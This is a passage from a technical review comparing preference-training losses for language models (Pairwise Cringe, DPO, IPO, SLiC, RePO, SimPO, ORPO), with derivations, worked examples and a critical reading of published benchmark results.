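Close pairs are also not necessarily the most informative. Shen and colleagues point out that responses from the same model resemble each other, which makes it hard for a reward model to rank them accurately. They suspect that forcing a model to separate such pairs makes its answers longer and less informative. A gate that concentrates training on close pairs may therefore favour the least reliable labels. If an annotator chose the worse answer and the model gives the better one more probability, the margin is negative and the gate stays open, so the loss has its strongest effect on a pair whose label is wrong.

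The method also trains the policy without a reference model or KL penalty to keep it from drifting, on the assumption that neither is needed. Xu and colleagues saw no degradation without them, though they say that adding one might help in some settings. The cross-entropy term on preferred responses offers some protection, because it keeps the model close to text chosen by people or a reward model. This term weakens as the gate closes, but so does the penalty on the rejected response. They tested only fairly small models and at most two rounds of training, so their results don't show how the loss would behave over a long run.

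### Fewer repetitions from GPT-2

Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on repetition, which a program can count exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to continue passages of web text and generated two continuations for each passage, one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and often repeats itself, and the other by a search that blocked repeated sequences. They kept the 49,285 pairs in which the greedy continuation repeated at least one three-token sequence from itself or from the passage, and always labelled the other continuation as preferred.

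Before preference training, the fine-tuned model repeated about 15.2 three-token sequences per response, compared with 0.9 in the human text. Training with DPO or the Pairwise Cringe loss brought repetition close to the human level, while the binary Cringe loss did slightly worse. The Pairwise Cringe model had the highest F1 against the human continuation, slightly ahead of DPO.

The gate's effect is clearer after a single round. Both losses had reduced repetition by then, the binary loss slightly more, with 1.18 repeats per response compared with 1.39 for the pairwise loss. But the binary loss made the rest of the text somewhat worse, lowering F1 from 0.1165 before preference training to 0.1125, while the pairwise loss raised it to 0.1236.

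That pattern fits the purpose of the gate. A repetitive continuation contains many ordinary words that should not be penalised, and the binary loss keeps lowering their probability after the repetition has become unlikely. However, the F1 scores differ by only about one point out of 100, and word overlap is a crude measure of quality when a passage has many reasonable continuations.

### AlpacaFarm and its judges

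The more important test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built so that researchers could compare preference-training methods cheaply. It supplies 20,000 instructions without responses, in addition to the 10,000 human comparisons. For the test, models answer 805 instructions from five public datasets. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which are language models with varied prompts, then compares each answer with one from OpenAI's Davinci-003.

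Xu and colleagues reported a win rate of 54.7% for the Pairwise Cringe loss, compared with 50.2% for DPO and 48.5% for PPO. They trained the Pairwise Cringe and DPO models themselves and averaged the results over three random seeds. For PPO, they evaluated a model that Dubois and colleagues had already trained.

The headline comparison with DPO is uneven because Pairwise Cringe's 54.7% comes from two rounds of training, while DPO's 50.2% comes from one. In the second round, the trained model wrote four responses to each of the 20,000 extra instructions, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The team then trained again from the SFT model on the original and new pairs together. They also applied this procedure to DPO and called the result Iterative DPO.

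| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise Cringe, hard gate | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe, soft gate | 52.0 | 54.7 |

With equal training, the Pairwise Cringe loss scored 1.8 points higher than DPO after one round and 1.1 points higher after two. DPO gained 3.4 points from its second round, which accounts for most of the headline 4.5-point gap between two rounds of Pairwise Cringe and one round of DPO.

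Dubois and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.7 points for each win rate, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Averaging three seeds reduces the effect of variation between training runs, but it doesn't triple the number of prompts, because all the models answer the same ones. Even if it did, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so neither lead over DPO clearly exceeds chance.

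The improvement over the binary loss, 6.1 points after one round and 7.0 after two, is more convincing. It shows that crudely converting pairs into good-or-bad labels wasted much of the data. In the same experiment with simulated rather than human preferences, the pairwise loss again did better, reaching 50.6% after one round, compared with 45.6% for the binary loss. DPO's figure in that setting, 46.8%, comes from a single run by Dubois and colleagues, so the pairwise loss's 3.8-point lead over DPO reflects differences in implementation and tuning as well as the choice of loss.

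The soft gate beat the hard gate by 4.2 points after one round and 4.8 after two. This gap may come more from comparing whole responses than from the smoother cut-off, because a hard gate has no slope and so removes the sequence-level path completely. The rejected response then loses probability directly only through the Cringe penalty, which was very weak if $\alpha$ was as small as in the soft version. A soft gate with its gradient blocked would separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

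All these results depend on judges that agree with people only moderately. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). They were also harsher than people on these models. The starting SFT model won 44.3% of comparisons when people judged and 36.7% when simulated annotators did. A win rate of 54.7% from simulated judges therefore can't be compared directly with the 55.1% that Dubois and colleagues' PPO model earned from human judges.

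Answer length is a further complication because AlpacaFarm's win rate does not correct for it. Both the people and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, and preference training makes answers longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 570 when Dubois and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of 16 samples.

Later results for DPO suggest that correcting for length can matter a great deal. Shen and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback's responses and then on the model's own responses, using the same reward model to rank both sets. Switching to its own responses raised the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate only from 20.8% to 23.7%. The average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Repeated rounds of DPO brought further improvement and still longer answers.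 Longer answers may also explain some of the second-round gains on AlpacaFarm.

### Iterative DPO outlasts the loss

No independent group appears to have published a test of the Pairwise Cringe loss. The evidence that it outperforms DPO therefore comes from one team's experiments with GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B.

The training procedure had more influence than the loss. In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Iterative DPO was only a row in a table of further results. A later version changed "Preference Optimization" in the title to "Iterative Preference Optimization". *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) credits Xu and colleagues with introducing Iterative DPO. That paper applied the same kind of procedure to the much larger Llama 2 70B and replaced the fixed reward model with the language model's own judgements. Xu, Sukhbaatar and Weston, three of the four researchers behind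 the Pairwise Cringe loss, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, but they trained with DPO.

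## Logistic, squared and hinge losses on the margin: DPO, IPO and SLiC

The Pairwise Cringe loss uses a gate to reduce a pair's effect on training, and developers must find the gate's bias and temperature by trial and error. DPO weights pairs in a similar way, but its weight follows from the RLHF objective and the Bradley-Terry model, so developers only have to choose β.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

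Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised reward that RLHF maximises, which for one prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The derivation combines the reward and the reference model into a single probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

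The partition function $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes these probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by −β and substituting $\pi^*$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The optimal policy produces the better response about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

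This solution was already known, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. (It doesn't cancel across prompts, which is a difficulty for relative preference optimisation.) What remains is the margin in log-ratios,

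$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and the model's probability that $y_w$ wins is $\sigma(\beta h)$. Putting the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum, and maximising the probability of the observed labels, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, this form can represent every reward function, each with exactly one policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such shifts affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, which is not true of a real network.

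The substitution also works with other models of preference. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for rankings of several responses, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) extends the method to ties.

### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

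Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, the probability of the wrong order under the policy's implied rewards. Every pair starts with $h = 0$ and a weight of 0.5. The invented pair from the first section has $h = 4$, so at β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, its weight is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 0.40. The weight would be 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.73 at a margin of −10. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

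They also checked how well DPO trades reward against KL divergence. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured reward and KL divergence throughout 22 training runs. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier itself as its reward.

On a harder task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison of the two methods, human judges chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time when instructed to favour concise summaries and 47% without that instruction.

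### Three penalties on the same margin

The cancellation of $Z(x)$ does not depend on the logistic function. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat predicting a preference label as binary classification, for which statisticians have devised many losses. Any such loss $f$ gives a preference loss $f(\beta h)$, as long as it slopes downwards at $h = 0$ so that training starts in the right direction. They prove that the policy minimising $f(\beta h)$ is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward function that minimises $f$ on the same data.

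DPO uses the logistic loss. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the squared distance from a target, and SLiC uses a hinge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, 1 - \beta h)$$

Tang and colleagues write IPO as $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which makes the target for $h$ $1/\beta$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$. Their β is therefore twice the original one, and the loss is otherwise the same up to an overall scale.

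The table below shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up when β = 0.1, relative to its push at the start of training. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down. The table gives relative values because optimisers such as Adam normalise away the overall scale of the gradient, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *RePO*.

| Margin, $h$ | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
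| −10 | 1.46 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.71 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3.0 | 0 |

At $h = 4$, IPO still pushes the invented pair's margin gently towards its target of 5, and at $h = 6$ it would pull the margin back. The hinge loss pushes at full strength until the margin reaches 10 and then stops. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

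### Labels that always agree

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, and that training can set the margin for this pair freely. Minimising the average loss over their labels gives a different margin for each method, as shown below for β = 0.1.

| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 | 10 |
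| 100% | no limit | 5 | 10 or more |

All three losses put the preferred response ahead, which Tang and colleagues connect to a classical result that any smooth convex loss with a downward slope at zero predicts the majority's choice. The losses differ in the size of the margin. DPO's margin satisfies $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, so under the Bradley-Terry model it recovers the true difference in rewards. IPO's margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is proportional to the majority's lead. The hinge loss gives a bare majority and a near-unanimous one the same margin.

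The last row shows DPO's problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, and no finite KL penalty can restrain a policy trained to maximise an infinite reward. Changing β affects how quickly the margin grows but does not limit it.

IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with a response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the dataset. This chance can't exceed 100%, so the KL penalty always has some effect. For example, if a prompt has only two responses, both equally common, and $y_w$ always beats $y_l$, then $y_w$ beats a random draw 75% of the time and $y_l$ 25% of the time, counting a response drawn against itself as half a win. The optimal margin is the difference between these chances divided by β. With β = 0.1, that is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is IPO's target.

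Tang and colleagues reproduce a small simulation from the IPO paper with three responses, in which A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. With their β set to 1, DPO's policy converges to producing A every time. In the same setting, the IPO loss is lowest at probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15% for A, B and C. Training with the hinge loss would stop at about 67%, 24% and 9%.

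They add that real preferences are almost never this consistent, so losses like DPO's behave reasonably well in practice. Most datasets, however, contain only one label for each pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. Instead, DPO is restrained because all pairs share one set of network weights. If similar pairs have opposite labels, the network can't widen the margin on both kinds without telling them apart. With enough training, it may learn to do that by memorising individual pairs, and its margins can then grow without limit again.

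### Mislabelled pairs

The same formulas show how wrong labels affect each loss. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model can't tell which, so it learns one margin for all similar pairs. At β = 0.1, DPO settles at a margin of 22 in the correct direction, IPO at 4 and the hinge at 10. The noise prevents DPO's margin from growing without limit, lowers IPO's slightly and leaves the hinge's unchanged.

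The outcome is worse if the model memorises the wrong labels. DPO then keeps widening the margin in the wrong direction, though more and more slowly. IPO stops at a margin of 5 in the wrong direction and the hinge loss stops at 10, so both limit the damage one bad label can do.

IPO has a weakness when the model already ranks a pair firmly against its label. At a margin of −50, IPO's push is 11 times as strong as at the start, while DPO's is about twice as strong and the hinge's is unchanged. A few badly mislabelled pairs could therefore dominate an IPO update. Such margins should be rare because IPO pulls every pair towards a margin of 5, but a model trained earlier with another loss might have them.

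The hinge and DPO losses have the opposite problem late in training. Their gradients on correctly labelled pairs shrink or vanish as those margins grow, so mislabelled pairs contribute a growing share of the total gradient. Tang and colleagues' list of classification losses includes the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{\beta h})^2$, which is known to be robust to outliers. It avoids this problem because its gradient shrinks when the margin is very negative as well as when it is very positive. They group it with the convex losses, but it is not convex, because it flattens at both ends. Its drawback is that the model also learns little from a correct label when it strongly prefers the wrong response.

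### Six losses under the same conditions

Tang and colleagues compared the logistic, squared and hinge losses with three others: the exponential loss $e^{-\beta h}$, the Savage loss and a squared loss that does not penalise margins above its target. They took human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabelled them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They used the same model for the final evaluation, so they knew exactly what the policies should have learnt.

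For each loss, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, training a smaller T5 model for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model and the win rate against a strong policy trained using the judge. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for win rates near 50%.

For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, peaking at about the same height and about the same KL divergence. The best β differed. It was around 1 for the two squared losses and around 10 for most of the others. For IPO, this corresponds to about 0.5 in its original notation. Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β may therefore mostly measure which loss that β suits.

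A Taylor expansion around $h = 0$ explains part of the difference:

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

The linear term widens the margin and the quadratic term pulls it back towards zero. Their relative strength depends on $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss. By this measure, DPO needs twice the β to restrain the policy as much as the squared loss does. But the exponential loss also has a ratio of 1, so it should behave like the squared loss, and in the experiment it behaved more like DPO. A loss's behaviour at large margins seems to matter more, since DPO and the exponential loss keep widening the margin however large it gets.

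The team then repeated the comparison with the original human labels, using a PaLM 2 model to judge 2,000 summaries from each policy against those of the SFT model. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and reached similar peak win rates. They were also roughly level when compared directly at β = 0.1. The value of β mattered more than the choice of loss. The experiments used small models and short summaries, so the result may not hold for chat models.

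### What the loss restrains and what a KL penalty would

The quadratic term in the expansion is an average of $h^2$ over pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty has the same gradient as this average when the responses are sampled from the current policy instead. The DPO, IPO and hinge losses therefore restrain the policy only on responses in the dataset, while a KL penalty restrains it on the responses it currently generates.

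The two can differ a lot. For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses 10% each and all other responses combined 80%.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Margin, $h$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 12% | 8% | 80% | 0.41 | 0.004 |
| Policy 2 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.153 |

Both policies have the same margin, so every loss of the form $f(\beta h)$ has the same value for both. But Policy 2's KL divergence from the reference model is nearly 40 times Policy 1's, and Policy 2 has almost stopped producing the preferred response. This failure can also happen in real training.

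Tang and colleagues built a similar counterexample from overlapping bell curves, in which lowering the offline penalty could leave the policy stuck far from the reference model. They also measured the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training language models. With a large β, the two rose and fell together, but the KL divergence varied far more, from about 0.3 to 32, while the offline penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. With a small β, the two were much less closely related. DPO's KL divergence varied slightly more than that of the other losses.

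DPO's derivation guarantees the KL-penalised optimum only at the exact minimum of the loss, with ideal data and an unrestricted policy. During ordinary training, β controls KL divergence only indirectly, so developers who care about drift need to measure the divergence itself.

### The hinge as published and as revised

The loss called SLiC so far is Tang and colleagues' version, which applies a hinge to DPO's log-ratios. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) published a different loss:

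$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

SLiC's hinge term compares raw log-probabilities, with no reference model. The likelihood term, weighted by λ, keeps the policy close to the SFT model by training it on a target response, either an SFT example or the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so the hinge term is zero once the preferred response is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one. The invented pair has a raw margin of −3, so its hinge term is 4. As with the Pairwise Cringe gate, a long preferred response may never reach the threshold.

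Zhao and colleagues also tested the loss on Reddit summaries. In 66% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained with it to those from a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The smaller model's summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal length people preferred the two models about equally. When the team trained directly on the human comparisons, which involved other models' summaries, the outputs kept getting longer without levelling off. Training on ranked samples from the SFT model was stable.

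Wu and colleagues returned to the hinge in 2025. RePO, their loss, applies it to the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}} = \max(0,\ \gamma - M), \qquad M = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Every pair with $M$ below $\gamma$ receives the same weight, and every other pair receives none. In one run with $\gamma = 0.4$, the share of pairs past the cut-off rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467. Wu and colleagues see this as useful filtering, since the model stops training on pairs it has already separated. But $M$ is computed without a reference model, so some pairs are past the cut-off before training begins. The invented pair started with a per-token margin of 0.50 and would have contributed nothing at $\gamma = 0.4$.

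RePO's performance depended heavily on $\gamma$, with moderate values working best. The best schedule lowered $\gamma$ during training, for instance from 1.0 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues also prove that, over a bounded range of margins, the hinge is the tightest convex approximation from below to a count of wrongly ordered pairs. But a loss that is convex in the margin is not convex in a neural network's weights, so this result doesn't justify their expectation that training will reach the global optimum.

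Their most useful experiment applies a hinge loss to DPO's own log-ratio margin, so only the shape of the loss changes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark that does not correct for response length. The models were trained on responses ranked by a reward model.

| Starting model and measure | SLiC-HF | IPO | DPO | DPO's margin with a hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
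| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length-controlled | 33.9 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary win rate | 32.5 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 29.3 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, length-controlled | 65.1 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, ordinary win rate | 60.5 | 58.4 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 53.7 | 53.5 | 58.8 | 64.2 |

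The hinge improved on DPO in all six rows, but the rows are not independent, and chance could explain some of the improvements. The hinge does not explain SLiC-HF's weaker performance on these two models, which is more likely due to its raw log-probability score or its likelihood term.

IPO trails DPO by nearly 8 points on both length-controlled measures, whereas Tang and colleagues found the two roughly equal. Wu and colleagues say they tuned every method thoroughly, so poor settings are not an obvious explanation. The order also changes with the model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SLiC-HF scored 24.1% by the length-controlled measure, IPO 22.3% and DPO 20.3%.

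### A policy that cannot express the reward

The proof that DPO's substitution excludes no reward assumed a policy that could take any form. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, under this constraint, DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express, and that what counts as closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

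Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the second-best response therefore always lowers that of the best one. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. The labels correctly mark the middling one as better, with a reward difference of 1. At β = 1, DPO fits them by setting θ to about 1. The middling response rises to 67%, the best falls to 9%, and the average reward drops to 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ the other way, because it would take account of the best response's reward. DPO would also do this if most comparisons were between the middling response and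 the best.

This failure occurs even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and training finds the true minimum, so cleaner labels, more data or a better optimiser would not prevent it. IPO and the hinge loss would not prevent it either, since they would push θ in the same direction on these comparisons. The example is deliberately extreme and does not show how often large models face such rigid trade-offs.

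Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's reward in the training loss. A penalty keeps the offsets to combinations that, near the reference model, would not change the optimal RLHF policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

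The results fit the theory but don't confirm it, because the offsets can also lower the loss on a difficult or mislabelled pair without changing the policy. This alone might reduce the harm that training does.

### Preferences that no reward can express

A policy of unlimited capacity would remove the problem Gopalan and colleagues describe, but DPO would still assume that each response has a single score and that preferences depend on differences between scores. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study DPO when people's preferences don't have this form.

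If p is the probability that one response is preferred to another, the log-odds of that preference are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle formed by A, B and C. They prove that the average squared curl over random triples of responses is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

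Preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle. Suppose that 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, so that each preference has log-odds of 1. The Bradley-Terry model then requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the majority preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best DPO can do is predict about 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C, however large the model is.

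Wills and colleagues split DPO's excess loss into three parts, due to limited capacity, curl and finite data. A large enough network can make the capacity part arbitrarily small, and more data reduces the finite-data part. The curl part remains, and under some further conditions they prove that it has a lower bound proportional to the average squared curl.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the developer wants. In the example above, DPO gets the probabilities wrong but still orders all three responses correctly. Wills and colleagues define accuracy as how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, and show that the shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$. This guarantee is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still permits a shortfall of 20 percentage points. They also caution that even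 perfect accuracy doesn't mean the model writes better answers.

Curl can also put responses in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges whose choices depend on what they notice as well as on what they value. It proves that when preferences are close to even, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, which discards any cyclic part. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears, so the fitted reward depends on the choice of comparisons as well as on people's values. In a three-item example, the fitted reward ranks B above A even though A is the item people would value most on reflection.

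IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it also gives each response one score. Its ideal margin for a single pair is proportional to $2p - 1$, and one set of scores can match every pair only if these values sum to zero around each triangle of responses. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but IPO cannot match them all, because 0.46 + 0.46 is not 0.76. Its compromise ranks responses by their average chance of winning. That average depends on which other responses are in the dataset, so two responses can change order when weak answers are added that only one of them beats easily.

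## Comparing responses without a reference model: SimPO and ORPO

DPO and IPO compare each response's log-probability under the policy with its log-probability under a frozen reference model. SimPO and ORPO, two losses from 2024, use only the policy's probabilities. This saves computation but removes the baseline that the reference model provided for each pair.

### A separate starting point for each pair

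Keeping the two models' margins apart in the DPO loss makes the reference model's role clearer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the policy's margin in total log-probability, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's margin, which is fixed for each pair. Subtracting $M_{\text{ref}}$ gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, whatever the length or style of the responses. Without the subtraction, the invented pair from the first section would count as wrongly ordered because its preferred response is longer. The average UltraFeedback pair would start with a margin of about 100 in favour of the preferred response under Mistral-7B-Instruct.

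*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes SimPO as replacing $M_{\text{ref}}$ with a constant. A constant can't correct for the length of individual responses, so SimPO and ORPO average the log-probability over tokens. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a loss from machine translation research, also drops the reference model but sums the log-probabilities over tokens instead of averaging them. It adds a likelihood term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

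Removing the reference model also removes the connection to the KL penalty. DPO takes its β from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of that penalty. In SimPO, β only scales the margin between the two responses, and no term in the loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

Removing the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. A simple DPO implementation runs both responses through both the policy and the reference model, which takes four forward passes per pair instead of two. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its method took about 20% less run time and 10% less memory per GPU than DPO when training Llama-3-8B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 70 to 140 GB less memory, which is the size of its weights at one or two bytes per parameter. DPO can also save this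 memory if developers compute the reference log-probabilities once, store two numbers for each pair and unload the reference model.

### SimPO's average and its required margin

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token. The loss also includes a required margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \bar{M} - \gamma\big), \qquad \bar{M} = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

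With β = 2 and γ = 1, the invented pair gives 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26. The gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta \bar{M})\left[\frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

so the pair's weight is $\sigma(-0.26)$, or 0.44. Before training, its per-token margin was 0.50 and its weight was 0.50.

A pair's weight falls to one half when it reaches the required margin, so the pair continues to contribute to training beyond that point. The weight is the same function as the Pairwise Cringe gate, with a bias of γ/β and a temperature of 1/β. At β = 2 the temperature is 0.5, which suits per-token averages much better than the value of 10 that Xu and colleagues reported. A larger β makes the cut-off sharper, and in the limit SimPO becomes RePO's hinge loss. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10 with γ/β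 fixed, SimPO's win rates improved and then levelled off.

Dividing by length gives both responses the same total push. In the invented pair, each token of the rejected response receives 1/25 of that push and each token of the preferred response receives 1/40. This is a drawback when a response is rejected for rambling, because each of its many tokens receives a weak push.

Meng and colleagues chose average log-probability because they consider it close to the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, it misordered almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly. It is not obvious that this matters, because although beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best, often ranks them by average log-probability, the team's AlpacaEval answers came from ordinary sampling, where a response's chance of being generated depends on its total log-probability.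 The effect on length is a better argument for the average.

Using a single γ also sets the same target margin for every pair, however much better the preferred response is. The best per-token margin, γ/β, varied widely between models. It was 0.80 for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback's responses and 0.12 for Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on its own. These values are close to the average margins that Shen and colleagues measured before preference training, 0.79 for UltraFeedback's responses and 0.003 for Mistral's own. The constant may therefore do on average what the reference model does for each pair. However, the two Llama-3 models do not fit this pattern. Their best values were 0.50 and 0.56, although only the second was trained on its own responses.

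SimPO relies on small learning rates and varied training data to prevent the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, and Gupta and colleagues found the same for Mistral and Llama 3. Both teams made only one pass through the training data. Meng and colleagues warn that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

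### ORPO's odds and its likelihood term

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) tries to limit drift with a likelihood term in the loss itself. This term does the work of SFT, so ORPO can train a pretrained model on preference pairs in a single stage. Let $P_w$ and $P_l$ be the exponentials of the two responses' average log-probabilities, which are roughly the probabilities of a typical token in each. The loss is

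$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

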